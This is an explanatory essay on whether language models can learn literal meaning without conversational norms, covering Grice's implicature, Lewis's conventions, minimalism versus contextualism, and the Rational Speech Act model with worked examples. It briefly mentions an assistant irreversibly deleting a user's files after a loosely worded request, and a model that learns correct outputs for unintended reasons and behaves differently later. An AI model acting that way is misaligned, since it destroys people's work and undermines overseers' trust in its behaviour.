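# Whether language models can learn what words literally mean without learning the norms for using them

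## Literal meaning, conversational norms and text prediction

A language model is a computer system that learns to predict text from a very large collection of human writing. The people who wrote that text had their own purposes and shared expectations about honesty, relevance and tact, which their readers relied on to work out what they meant. Linguists and philosophers of language therefore distinguish the literal meaning of a sentence, which comes from its words and their arrangement, from what else a person can convey by using it. It is an open question whether a language model could learn literal meaning without also learning these expectations, and whether a model that had learned both might still disregard the expectations. The answer matters to philosophers and experimenters, and also to people who use language models as assistants, because they seldom spell out everything they want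 when they make a request.

Three examples illustrate the distinction. A teacher says "Some of the students passed." The sentence is true if at least one student passed, so it is also true if every student did, but most hearers will conclude that some failed. At dinner, a guest asks "Can you pass the salt?" A neighbour who says "yes" and goes on eating has answered the literal question, which is about ability, but ignored the request. Finally, someone gives an AI assistant access to a computer and tells it to "delete the old files". The instruction doesn't specify how old a file must be, or whether the permission covers a tax return from five years ago, the only copy of a photograph, or a colleague's folder.

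Semantics is the study of literal meaning, and pragmatics is the study of what speakers convey and do by using sentences in context. Each term can also refer to a person's or a system's knowledge of what that field studies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future". A hearer can understand every word of this sentence and still not know whether the speaker means it as a prediction, an order or a threat.

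One sentence entails another if the first cannot be true unless the second is too. For example, "Three of the students passed" entails "Some of the students passed". An implicature is something a speaker conveys without literally saying it, such as "not all" from "some". A common way to tell them apart is to try taking back the extra content. A speaker can say "Some of the students passed; indeed, all of them did" without contradiction, but not "Three of the students passed; indeed, none of them did". The test is a good guide but not a definition, because an implicature can also be entailed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example of someone who is asked "Is Tom 65 or blind?" and replies that Tom is 65. The reply both conveys and entails that Tom is 65 or blind.

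Implicatures change with the conversation, while the literal meaning stays the same. If a colleague asks the teacher "Do you know whether all the students passed?" and the teacher answers "Some of them passed", the colleague would naturally conclude that the teacher does not know about the rest. An utterance's intended meaning is what the speaker means by it on a given occasion, whether literal or not.

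### What is said and what is implicated

The standard account of implicature comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who developed it in response to a dispute about logic. Logicians define "some" as "at least one" and give similarly minimal definitions of "and", "or" and "if", but in everyday speech these words seem to mean more. One side regarded the extra meaning as a defect of natural language, and the other held that ordinary words have a logic of their own. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that the difference in meaning was largely an illusion, which both sides accepted because they had overlooked the conditions that govern conversation.

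His account starts from a restricted sense of "say", in which what a speaker says stays close to the conventional meaning of the words but still depends partly on context. Someone who overhears "He is in the grip of a vice" knows the speaker has said that some male either has a bad habit or is caught in a tool. To identify fully what the speaker said, the hearer must also know who "he" is, when the speaker spoke, and which sense of "vice" the speaker intended. Similarly, when a user tells an assistant to "delete the old files", which files the phrase refers to is part of what the user said, so the assistant needs context even to identify what was said.

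What a speaker implicates is further removed from the literal meaning of the words. In Grice's opening example, A asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and B replies that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". With the last remark, B has said only that the friend has not been to prison, but may well have implicated that the friend is the sort of person to give in to temptation.

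To explain how hearers get from one to the other, Grice proposed the Cooperative Principle, which holds that participants in a conversation will make the contribution that its accepted purpose or direction requires at that stage. He placed four groups of maxims under it, with names that echo Kant. Under Quantity, a speaker gives as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Under Quality, a speaker does not say what he believes to be false or lacks adequate evidence for. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant", and Grice admitted that its brevity hid problems he could not yet solve. Under Manner, a speaker is brief and orderly and avoids obscurity and ambiguity.

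The hearer infers "not all" from "some" by combining the literal meaning, that at least one student passed, with the presumption that the teacher is cooperating. A teacher who knew that everyone had passed could have said so in the same number of words, and the hearer would have welcomed the news, so "some" would have given less information than the exchange required. The teacher is therefore in no position to say "all". If the teacher has seen every mark, some students must have failed to pass. The teacher can foresee this reasoning and has done nothing to block it. Without the assumption that the teacher has seen every mark, the hearer can conclude only that the teacher doesn't know whether all the students passed, so the same words can carry either implicature.

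Hearers use the literal meaning of words to work out conversational implicatures. Grice lists this conventional meaning first among the things they rely on, before the maxims, the context and background knowledge. He concludes that conversational implicatures are, at least initially, not part of the meaning of the expressions that give rise to them. His conclusion is a starting point for arguing that literal meaning is separate from use.

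Speakers also break the maxims, and hearers draw conclusions from how they do it. A speaker may violate a maxim quietly, which is likely to mislead the hearer. He may opt out openly ("my lips are sealed"), or find that two maxims clash. He may also flout a maxim, breaking it so blatantly that the hearer looks for a reason. In the best-known example, a philosophy teacher recommends a pupil for a job by writing only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The teacher evidently knows more and realizes that the reader wants more, so the reader infers that the teacher thinks the pupil is bad at philosophy but would rather not write it down.

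"Can you pass the salt?" falls outside Grice's definition of implicature, which covers cases in which a speaker states something, although he did say that his scheme should be widened to cover directing the actions of others. Such a request is usually called an indirect speech act. *Indirect speech acts* (Searle, 1979) describes utterances in which a speaker means what he says and also means something more. For example, "I want you to do it" serves as a statement and, primarily, as a request. Any request for the salt assumes that the hearer can reach it. Nobody at the table doubts this, so the question would be pointless unless the speaker wanted the salt. English has adapted to this use, and people say "Can you please pass me the salt?" LibreTexts' *Saying meaning and doing* observes that "please" seems to add nothing to the literal content here. The word would be out of place in a sincere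 question about somebody's reach.

One of the well-known difficulties with Grice's account is that it predicts inferences hearers almost never make. "Several students passed" is also more informative than "Some of the students passed", so by the same reasoning a hearer of the second sentence should conclude that the first is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an unsolved problem, and reports the alternative view that the step from "some" to "not all" is partly a custom that speakers pick up from one another. If that is right, general principles of rational conversation are not enough to work out what people convey. A learner must also find out which contrasts a community treats as significant, and can do so only from how its members talk.

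### Three kinds of norm

A norm of use is a shared standard by which a use of language counts as right or wrong. The phrase covers three quite different things, and people arguing about language models often switch between them without noticing.

A semantic norm is a standard for applying words correctly, such as calling only tigers "tiger". A conversational norm is a standard for contributing to a conversation, such as Grice's maxims. A social or moral norm is a standard of conduct that is not about language but shapes what people say and what they take a request to permit. A speaker can break any of the three kinds of norm with the sentence "Some of the students passed". A learner of English who believes that "some" means "most" misapplies the word. A teacher who knows that everyone passed and says "some" to worry the class uses the word correctly but breaks a conversational norm. A teacher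 who truthfully announces the result in front of the one pupil who failed may be accurate and relevant, but breaks a social or moral norm by being unkind.

Grice himself separated the last two kinds. He distinguished "aesthetic, social, or moral" maxims, such as "Be polite", from the conversational maxims, which he tied to the particular purposes that talk serves. The word "cooperative" can obscure this distinction. Davies (2000) argues that linguists who adopted the Cooperative Principle have often misread it as a claim about cooperation in the everyday sense, when the idea running through Grice's work is rationality. One of Grice's own examples supports this reading: two people can cooperate in mending a car even though each intends to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. Conversation likewise requires a common immediate aim but not goodwill. Skill with the conversational maxims,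 in a person or a model, therefore does not by itself show consideration for others.

The kinds of norm are easiest to confuse in the case of truthfulness, because a lie breaks the conversational maxim of Quality and is usually also morally wrong. But a lie need not misuse any words. A person who shouts "tiger" to clear a campsite relies on the word having its ordinary meaning. So the claim that "tiger" has conditions of correct application does not by itself imply that anyone who understands the word is obliged to be honest.

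The instruction "delete the old files" involves all three kinds of norm. What counts as "old" and as a "file" is a matter of correct application. Whether the user would have mentioned exceptions, or expected the assistant to recognise them unaided, depends on how much information people normally put into a request. A rule of conduct forbids irreversibly destroying a colleague's work because of a loosely worded request, and it would still apply if the instruction had been given by gesture. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, lists among the risks an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate. The considerations in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026)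 include keeping actions in proportion to the objective and preferring reversible ones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asks in *Claude's Constitution* for requests to be read "neither too literally nor too liberally". Its example of reading too literally is a model that offers one word to a user who asked for "a word that means happy" and would have liked several to choose from. These documents record what the developers intend, but not how far the models comply.

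### How a language model learns from text

To train a language model, software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) surveys models trained on about 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. To produce text, the model selects a likely token, adds it to the sequence and predicts again.

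A model with only this training is called a base model. Its training objective contains no term for truth, meaning or politeness. But the model can learn any regularity that improves its predictions, and the norms for using words produce many of them. For example, a writer who has written "Some of the students passed, but" is likely to mention those who failed next. When a character in a novel asks "Can you pass the salt?", another character is more likely to reach for the salt than to say whether they are physically able to pass it.

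Most people use a language model only after post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Chang and Bergen describe two common forms of it. In one, developers continue the prediction training on selected examples of good answers and of instructions correctly followed. In the other, they use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and base the reward on an estimate of which responses people would prefer. Developers also reward success at tasks. Post-training is therefore a second possible source of any behaviour that follows conversational norms. If an assistant treats "Can you pass the salt?" as a request, it may have learned to do so from written dialogue or from people's ratings of its answers. Results from an assistant therefore do not show what prediction alone can teach, and results from a base model are weak evidence of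 how an assistant will treat somebody's files.

OpenAI acknowledges that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations unlike those it was trained on.

### Four separate questions

Whether a language model can learn what words mean without learning the norms for using them is partly a conceptual question about whether a theorist can specify the literal meaning of a sentence without mentioning any norm of use. Grice's account seems to allow this, at least for conversational norms, because it treats literal meaning as an input to the reasoning about what a speaker conveys, not a result of it. The separation is much harder to draw on the use theory of meaning, which holds that an expression has its meaning because of how people use it. Experiments on models will not settle the conceptual question by themselves, since each side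 can redescribe the other's results.

Even if literal meaning is distinct from conversational norms, a model that learns from text alone might not be able to separate them, because it sees only the sentences that people chose to write. People who know that everyone passed rarely write that some did, so "some" will appear mostly where "all" is false or where the writer does not know whether it is true. The model has to discover that this pattern reflects writers' choices and is not part of what "some" means. Remarks such as "some, indeed all" provide a clue, but formal analysis is needed to determine whether text contains enough clues of this sort.

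Only tests on a given model can show what it has learned. Text might contain all the information needed to separate literal from implied meaning, but a model trained on it might still store a blend of the two if the blend predicts well enough. Conversely, a model might fail to learn the distinction from prediction but learn it in post-training.

Finally, a model might be indifferent to the norms, meaning that it knows what they require but this knowledge has no influence on what it does. Indifference is a stricter condition than dishonesty, because a swindler constantly uses his knowledge of the maxims. Grice hoped to show that observing the maxims is reasonable for anyone who cares about the goals central to conversation, such as exchanging information and influencing others, but he was unsure that he could establish even this. His argument would not apply to an agent that did not care about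 those goals. Testing how well such an agent distinguished "some" from "not all" would not show whether a user should trust it with the old files.

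## The view that literal meaning stands apart from use

For philosophers who separate literal meaning from use, the literal meaning of "Some of the students passed" is the condition under which the sentence is true, namely that at least one student passed. A theorist can state this condition without mentioning speakers, their purposes or the norms they follow. These philosophers do not deny that words mean what they do because of how people have used them. If English speakers had always applied "tiger" to teapots, it would mean teapot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* contrasts his position with the slogan "meaning is use". Grice thought that some features of how people use a sentence are due to its meaning, while others have different causes.

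Many theorists of language have arranged their subject in layers that fit this view. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) cites the philosopher David Kaplan's advice to put syntax (the rules for arranging words) at the bottom, build semantics on it, and build pragmatics on semantics. If the layers depend on one another in this order, someone could in principle have syntax and semantics without pragmatics.

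### Grice's two tests

Conversational implicatures are cancellable, as "some, indeed all" showed. The speaker can explicitly take back the extra content, or the situation can cancel it. For example, someone who says "or" normally conveys that she doesn't know which option is true. But a parent running a treasure hunt can say "The prize is in the garden or in the attic" and add "I know which, but I'm not telling you". She may not even need to add this, because the children know who hid the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speaker whose cautious wording suggests some doubt about whether he sees something red. He can add that he does not mean to imply any doubt, and his original remark may still be true.

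Other suggestions cannot be withdrawn. "Sam has stopped smoking, though he never smoked" makes no sense, because the verb "stop" itself requires that Sam once smoked.

An implicature is also calculable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conversational implicatures roughly as things a hearer can work out from how the speaker said something. The hearer doesn't have to go through the reasoning consciously, as long as an argument like the one from "some" to "not all" is available.

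The two tests sort what lies outside the truth conditions into more than one category. Grice discusses a speaker who says "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave". The word "therefore" commits the speaker to the view that the man's bravery follows from his nationality. Grice denied that the speaker has strictly said this, and he did not want to call the sentence false if the bravery does not follow. He called the commitment a conventional implicature, because it comes from the meaning of the word and not from reasoning about the conversation. So a word's conventional meaning can include more than its contribution to truth conditions, and linguists still disagree about where to draw that line. This only slightly weakens the case for separating meaning from conversational norms, since "therefore" carries the same commitment whatever the purpose of the conversation.

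Cancellability on its own is weak evidence. A speaker can also say "I went to the bank, and I don't mean the river", which selects one sense of an ambiguous word. Someone who believes that "some" has two senses, "at least one" and "some but not all", can explain "some, indeed all" in the same way. Grice answered that theorists should not add a second sense if general reasoning already predicts the extra content. The case for keeping "not all" out of the literal meaning therefore depends mostly on calculability. It is also supported by the fact that words for "some" in many unrelated languages give rise to the same inference, which would be a remarkable coincidence if each word were ambiguous.

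Another reason Grice kept conversational norms out of word meanings is that people have similar expectations when nobody is talking. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. If a general expectation about helping explains why people hand over the right number of screws, it may also explain why they give the right amount of information. The meaning of "some" would then not need to include that expectation.

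### Understanding new sentences

Most readers will never have seen the sentence "Some of the students who own tortoises failed the harbour pilots' exam", yet they understand it immediately, so they cannot have learned its meaning from earlier uses of it. The usual explanation is that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they are arranged, a property called compositionality. In *General Semantics*, the philosopher David Lewis asked what sort of thing a meaning is, and what form the rules take for building the meaning of a compound from the meanings of its parts.

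The standard answer explains "some" and "all" in terms of groups. "Some A are B" is true when at least one member of group A also belongs to group B, and "All A are B" is true when every member of A does. With these rules and an account of the remaining words, a hearer can work out when the tortoise sentence would be true.

Compositionality also provides a test of what "some" contributes to a sentence's meaning. Suppose a school inspector says "If some of the students passed, the school will keep its licence", and every student passed. The school clearly keeps its licence, but the inspector's sentence would not cover this case if "some" meant "some but not all". Here "some" contributes only the weaker meaning, "at least one", to the larger sentence. This is better evidence than cancellation because the inspector has not taken anything back.

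However, the argument shows only that people do not learn what each sentence means from past uses of that sentence. It doesn't show where the meanings of single words come from. A philosopher who thinks that norms of use constitute those meanings can agree that the norms for several words combine into a norm for a sentence.

### Lewis on languages and conventions

If a meaning is a truth condition, something still has to connect it to the people who speak the language. Lewis proposed an answer in "Languages and Language" (1975). *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) counts him among the few authors who have tried to say what in a population's behaviour makes one interpretation of its language the right one.

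Lewis begins by treating languages as abstract objects. A language L is a function that assigns a truth condition to each of its sentences. In this sense there are endlessly many languages, and nobody speaks most of them. One of them is exactly like English except that "some" means "none". It exists in the way a board game exists once somebody has specified its rules, even if nobody has played it.

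A population's behaviour then determines which of these languages it uses. Lewis (1992) restated his account in *Meaning Without Use*. People are truthful in L if they use its sentences only when those sentences are true in L, and trusting in L if they expect the same of others. A population uses L when its members have a convention of truthfulness and trust in L. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that expectations keep in place, such as driving on the left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a convention of language requires that everyone is truthful and trusting in L and believes that the others are, and that this belief gives each person a reason to be so too. People must also prefer general conformity, there must be another language that could have served as well, and all of this must be common knowledge.

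Lewis uses truthfulness, which corresponds to one of Grice's maxims, only to explain why a certain language belongs to a certain population, not to define what its sentences mean. The truth condition of "Some of the students passed" concerns students and passing, and it would be the same if nobody spoke English. Lewis also makes no use of relevance, brevity or tact. And a person can know which language a population uses without joining in its convention. A codebreaker who reads an enemy's messages relies on the senders being truthful with one another in their code, but she does not intend to be truthful with them.

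Schwarz, in *Trust and Dyadic Conventions*, finds the condition on trust in Lewis's account mostly redundant, because anyone who takes part in a convention of truthfulness in English already expects others to say "it's raining" only when they believe it is. If he is right, the account only needs to be simplified. Jackman raises a more serious objection in *Convention and Language*. He argues that Lewis's account requires each speaker to be "conceptually autonomous", which conflicts with what we say about people's beliefs when we assume that they share a language. For example, we normally take a man who cannot tell an elm from a beech to mean elm by "elm", because he shares a language with botanists. It is hard to derive that meaning from his own beliefs and expectations. Jackman keeps the idea that language has conventions but proposes a different account of how a population is related to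 its language.

Another problem is that speakers' truthfulness barely distinguishes English from a language just like it except that "some" means "some but not all". Well-informed people who follow Grice's maxims rarely say "some" when they know that "all" is true, so they are nearly always truthful in both languages. Lewis discusses a similar case. Among devout believers, a sentence might mean that Max likes cookies or that God knows that Max likes cookies. Everyone thinks that either both are true or neither is, so nobody's behaviour favours one interpretation much over the other. Lewis chooses between them by looking at the rules for the whole language, since the sentence contains words for Max, liking and cookies, but none for God or knowing. Similarly, rules that must also cover the inspector's "if some" and "some, indeed all" favour the weaker, English meaning of "some". Whether a learner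 who has only text can reach the same conclusion depends on how much evidence of this kind the text contains.

Lewis needed such rules for a more basic reason too. Almost all the sentences of English are longer than a million words, since there are infinitely many sentences and only finitely many short ones. Nobody will ever utter them, so nobody will ever utter them falsely, and people are trivially truthful in every language that agrees with English about the sentences they do use. Lewis had once tried to solve this with probabilities. On that proposal, people trust a sentence S to the extent that the following ratio is greater than one:

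probability that someone utters S, given that S is true ÷ probability that someone utters S, given that S is false

He later gave up the proposal. If someone uttered an enormous, tangled sentence, hearers would suppose that the speaker was trying to win a bet, filibustering or raving. They would not take the utterance as a sign that the sentence was true, so the ratio would be about one.

Lewis's final answer was extrapolation. Use settles the meanings of the sentences people actually use, those meanings settle the rules, and the rules settle the meanings of all other sentences. But many different sets of rules agree on the used sentences and disagree elsewhere, a well-known difficulty that the philosopher Saul Kripke had raised in his reading of Wittgenstein. Lewis's example is an ordinary grammar of English with an added rule that any expression with more than forty occurrences of the word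 "cabbage" means that God is great. He called such grammars "bent" and ordinary ones "straight", and held that to extrapolate is to continue with straight rules. He admitted that straight grammars might not all agree, but thought it reasonable to hope they would, because the used part of the language is large and varied. He also warned that a theory that uses the distinction to explain meaning can't define "straight" as "easy to express in our language", because that would be circular. The theorist may therefore have to accept the difference between straight and bent as basic, and a learner, human or artificial, must have some tendency to prefer straight rules.

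### Minimalists and contextualists

Lewis assumed that sentences have truth conditions, and simplified his account by setting aside words such as "I" and "now". Other philosophers disagree about how often a sentence has a truth condition independently of the situation in which someone utters it. Gvoždiak distinguishes two camps, neither of them uniform. Minimalists, who include Emma Borg, Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, believe that words and grammar give a sentence a minimal content that is true or false, without any deeper influence from context. Contextualists, such as François Recanati and Robyn Carston, believe that a sentence has no such content until context contributes to it.

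Minimalists allow context a small role. Cappelen and Lepore accept a short list of words, including "I", "that" and "now", whose reference obviously varies with the occasion. Borg's version is especially relevant to language models because she argues that a hearer can work out the minimal content from the words and grammar by formal steps, without guessing what the speaker has in mind.

Charles Travis, another contextualist, describes a woman named Pia who paints the russet leaves of her Japanese maple green. When a photographer asks for something green to use in a picture, Pia says "The leaves are green", and she seems to be right. When a botanist asks for green leaves to study their chemistry, she says the same thing and seems to be wrong. Both times, her words have the same meanings and refer to the same leaves, with the same paint on them. So whether Pia spoke truly depends on what people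 needed to know about the leaves, as well as on the meanings of her words and the facts about the leaves. Travis concludes that the sentence has no truth condition of its own. Replacing "green" with "naturally green" does not solve the problem, because the purposes of the conversation also affect how much of a leaf must be green and what counts as natural.

A minimalist can reply that Pia's sentence literally says the same thing both times, that the leaves are green. Whether paint is enough to make a leaf green is a question about colour, not about English, and a theory of meaning does not have to answer it. Pia also conveyed something more specific to each person, and our sense that she was right once and wrong once is a reaction to what she conveyed. Cappelen and Lepore support this with the way people report speech. Someone who overheard both conversations can say "Pia told both of them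 that the leaves were green". Words that really do change their reference can't be reported this way. If Pia says "I am hungry", a listener can't report it by saying "Pia said that I am hungry". Cappelen and Lepore also argue that stories like Travis's can be told about nearly every word, and that if each of them showed a change in content, it would be a mystery how people in different situations ever say the same thing.

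Contextualists answer that ordinary speakers never notice these minimal contents, so their purpose is unclear. One possible purpose is to settle what a speaker is answerable for. When a witness says something true but misleading, lawyers want to know exactly what she said, and a minimal content gives them something to hold her to. This seems to me a reasonable role for the minimal contents of some sentences, but it does not show that every sentence has one.

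The word "some" raises a further difficulty. Suppose a head teacher announces "If some of the students passed, we'll hold a resit; if all of them passed, we'll hold a party". If "some" means "at least one", the school will hold both a resit and a party when everyone passes, but hardly anyone would understand the announcement that way. Hearers appear to add "not all" to the first clause before they work out what the whole announcement says, whereas on Grice's account they start from what the speaker said and then work out the implicature. Some linguists respond that the grammar of the first clause contains a silent counterpart of "only", which would make "not all" part of the sentence's literal meaning. A minimalist can insist that the announcement literally promises both events if everyone passes, and that hearers replace this odd content with something sensible. On both replies, the basic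 meaning of "some" is still "at least one", but pragmatics is not simply a last step that begins when semantics has finished.

Literal meaning could also be separate from use even if it isn't a truth condition. *Fostering Liars* describes Paul Pietroski's proposal that meanings are instructions for finding and combining concepts. On this proposal, the meaning of "near a window" does not determine which things are near a window. A learner could then know what every word in a language means and still need other abilities to tell whether a sentence is true.

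Minimalists and contextualists disagree about an instruction such as "delete the old files". Minimalists hold that it has a literal content, which concerns files that are old. Contextualists think this is not yet an instruction anyone could obey or disobey, because nobody has said what counts as old. In practice, an assistant needs a standard of age on either view. Contextualism is therefore a much stronger objection to the claim that literal meaning can be used alone than to the claim that it is distinct from conversational norms.

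### The Rational Speech Act model

The Rational Speech Act model turns Grice's picture into arithmetic. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced it in 2012, and researchers have since applied it to hyperbole, vagueness, politeness and other phenomena. It has three parts, each of which uses the one before. A literal listener knows only which sentences are true in which situations. A speaker chooses sentences by considering what the literal listener would conclude. Finally, a pragmatic listener hears a sentence and reasons backwards about why this speaker chose it. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) gives the formulas in a version where every sentence costs the same. With a term for cost included, they are:

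- Literal listener: L0(w | u) ∝ T(u, w) × P(w)
- Speaker: S1(u | w) ∝ exp(α × [log L0(w | u) − C(u)])
- Pragmatic listener: L1(w | u) ∝ S1(u | w) × P(w)

In these formulas, u is a sentence and w is a possible situation, or "world". T(u, w) is 1 if the sentence is true in that world and 0 if it is false. P(w) is the probability of the world before anyone speaks. C(u) is the cost of the sentence, for instance its length. The number α, called rationality, determines how strongly the speaker favours the better sentence. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so each calculation ends by scaling the numbers to add up to 1. The second line models a Gricean speaker, who weighs how informative a sentence is against its cost.

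Suppose two worlds are equally likely at the start. In one, some but not all of the students passed, and in the other, all of them did. The speaker can say "some" or "all", neither word has a cost, and α is 1.

"Some" is true in both worlds, so a literal listener who hears it gives each world a probability of 1/2. "All" is true only in the all-world, so a literal listener who hears it gives that world a probability of 1.

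With α at 1 and no costs, the speaker chooses each sentence in proportion to the probability that the literal listener, on hearing it, would give to the actual world. In the not-all world, "some" scores 1/2 and "all" scores 0, so she always says "some". In the all-world, "some" scores 1/2 and "all" scores 1. These add up to 3/2, so she says "some" with probability (1/2) ÷ (3/2) = 1/3, and "all" with probability 2/3.

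The pragmatic listener hears "some" and compares the two explanations. The speaker would always say "some" in the not-all world and would say it a third of the time in the all-world. Since the two worlds were initially equally likely, the listener assigns "not all" a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

| | Not-all world | All-world |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's probability after "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
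| Literal listener's probability after "all" | 0 | 1 |
| Speaker's chance of saying "some" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Speaker's chance of saying "all" | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's probability after "some" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The result is a probability rather than a certainty, which suits an inference that speakers can cancel. It also depends on what the listener assumes about the speaker. If α is 4, the speaker in the all-world says "some" only once in 17 times, and the pragmatic listener's confidence in "not all" rises to 17/18, or about 94%. If the speaker is instead truthful but has no interest in being informative, and picks at random from the true sentences, she says "some" half the time in the all-world, and the listener's confidence is 2/3. That is still higher than the literal listener's confidence, because the speaker could have said "all" and didn't.

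The table of truth values, T, stays the same in all of these variations. Theorists can change the speaker's rationality, costs or aims without altering what "some" means, and they can run the literal listener with no speaker at all. This is the separation view in its most explicit form. But the modeller assumes the separation from the start. If the model predicts people's judgements well, the assumption is useful, but a model without a separate literal stage might predict them equally well.

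Gvoždiak recommends this approach for language models because it concerns optimization rather than the evaluation of truth, and he thinks this focus suits systems that predict. The speaker does optimize, by trying to get the listener to the right world, but the standard literal listener only applies truth conditions.

The modeller also has to decide which sentences the speaker could have used. Suppose we add "some but not all" to the list. In the not-all world it scores 1 and "some" scores 1/2, so the speaker now says "some" only 1/3 of the time there, as in the all-world. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" goes back to giving "not all" a probability of 1/2, and the implicature disappears. A penalty for the longer phrase partly restores it. If the penalty lowers the score of "some but not all" to 1/4, the speaker in the not-all world says "some" 2/3 of the time, and the listener gives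 "not all" a probability of 2/3. So the prediction depends on the alternatives and their penalties, neither of which follows from the truth conditions.

### Language models as parts of the model

Researchers used to write these lists by hand, which limited them to small sets of examples. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, let language models do some of this work. One component of their framework proposes alternative sentences or interpretations, another evaluates them, and fixed rules select among the results. Their first case study is a game in which a speaker describes one of several objects so that a listener can pick it out. Language models propose descriptions and judge whether each is true of each object. The program then calculates the share of the other objects for which each description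 is false. If no description rules out all of them, the program prompts for more detail, for up to five rounds.

Across three case studies, the language models were good at proposing alternatives. As evaluators, they did better on intuitive judgements than on theoretical or formal ones. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to take the theorist's quantities directly from a language model, although the finding covers several kinds of evaluation and is not specific to judgements of truth.

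*On the Same Wavelength?* used language models within the Rational Speech Act model. It adapts a party game in which one player sees a number between 0 and 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and gives a clue to help a partner guess the number. For a target of 70 on the hot-cold scale, the clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76.3. The researchers built 100 problems with 708 participants and collected 40 guesses for each clue. They then tested assistants current in early 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and open models of several sizes.

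As listeners, the largest models came close to human accuracy, and the guesses of the best model in each family typically correlated above 0.9 with the average human guess. The researchers then used each model's own guesses as the literal listener and added the speaker and pragmatic listener, but this did not significantly improve accuracy. They suggest that the models' guesses were too concentrated on a few values for the extra reasoning to change much, or that the models were already making pragmatic inferences. When the researchers asked models to reason in writing first, many of the written steps compared the clue with alternatives.

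The results were different for giving clues. The program took 32 candidate clues from a language model and favoured those that would lead a listener to the right number. When Qwen3 32B, an open model, gave the clues and people guessed, the average error fell from 15.48 points to 11.92. When the model reasoned in writing first, the error fell from 14.23 to 11.61. People still wrote better clues, with an average error of 8.98.

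These experiments show that the two kinds of system can work together, but they are weak evidence that a language model has a separate literal stage. The researchers assumed that the model's guess could stand in for the literal listener, but their own explanation of the listening results casts doubt on this. "Early winter" has no literal position on a scale from hot to cold, so even the first guess requires some idea of why a player would choose that clue. All the models had also been post-trained. The researchers favour a middle position, in which models can learn much of pragmatics from data but still gain from explicit reasoning in some cases.

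### Predictions for models trained on text

If literal meaning stands apart from use as these philosophers describe, a system that learns from text should be able to learn literal meaning and use it alone. It should be able to say that "Some of the students passed" is true when every student passed, even if it would never describe the results that way. It should also give "some" the same meaning in the inspector's conditional and in long sentences that are not in its training data.

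It should also be possible to change one kind of knowledge without changing the other. Telling the model that the teacher has seen only half the marks, or that she is trying to mislead her audience, should change its view of what she conveyed but not of what her sentence entails. Further training should be able to alter how a model draws implicatures without affecting its judgements of entailment. A particular training method might still blend the two kinds of knowledge, but the view predicts that nothing about meaning itself prevents their separation. A single model that passed all of these tests while ignoring the conversational norms would support the view, although a philosopher who thinks that norms constitute meaning could reply that the model had still learned the norms for applying words correctly.

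## The view that meaning is constituted by norms of use

That reply belongs to a tradition that holds there is no fact about what "some" or "tiger" means apart from how people use the word. Philosophers in this tradition disagree about whether "use" refers to what people do with a word or what they are supposed to do with it. Norms are part of meaning itself only on the second reading.

### Wittgenstein on use and rules

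In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) describes a shopkeeper who receives a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens a drawer marked "apples", finds the colour sample next to "red" in a table, and counts to five, taking out an apple of that colour at each number. When an imagined questioner asks what "five" means, Wittgenstein answers that he was talking only about how people use the word.

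Wittgenstein's best-known example is a language with four words. A builder calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam", and an assistant brings the stone he has learned to bring at that call. Wittgenstein imagines a tribe that has only this language and teaches it to children by training. An adult points to a slab and says "slab". With different training, the same pointing would have led the child to understand the word quite differently. A child trained to jump back at the word, for example, might have learned it as a warning. Wittgenstein calls the words, together with the actions that go with them, a "language-game".

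Wittgenstein asks why we should call "Slab!" a shortened form of "Bring me a slab" rather than call the English sentence a lengthened form of "Slab!", since the builders have no longer sentence to shorten. The call means what it does because of its role in their work. But their language is simpler than English, because they cannot say one thing and convey another, as a guest does by asking "Can you pass the salt?" to request the salt. For the builders, knowing what "slab" means is the same as knowing what to do when someone calls it, but it does not follow that the two are the same in English.

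Wittgenstein says that for a large class of cases, "though not for all", "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". The English translation presents this as a definition of "meaning", but *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* reports Hanna Pitkin's view that the German verb should be translated as "explained", not "defined". The remark also leaves open what counts as use. McGinn (2024), in *Frege and Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy*, quotes Peter Hacker's gloss, "the manner in which it is to be, and normally is, used". Hacker's phrase combines a norm with a regularity, and much of the later dispute is about whether meaning needs both.

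The passages on following a rule make the norm more prominent. A pupil has learned to continue number series, and his teacher has tested him on numbers up to 1000. The teacher then tells him to keep adding 2 past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way. Apparently he finds it natural to take the order as "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000", and all his earlier answers fit that rule too.

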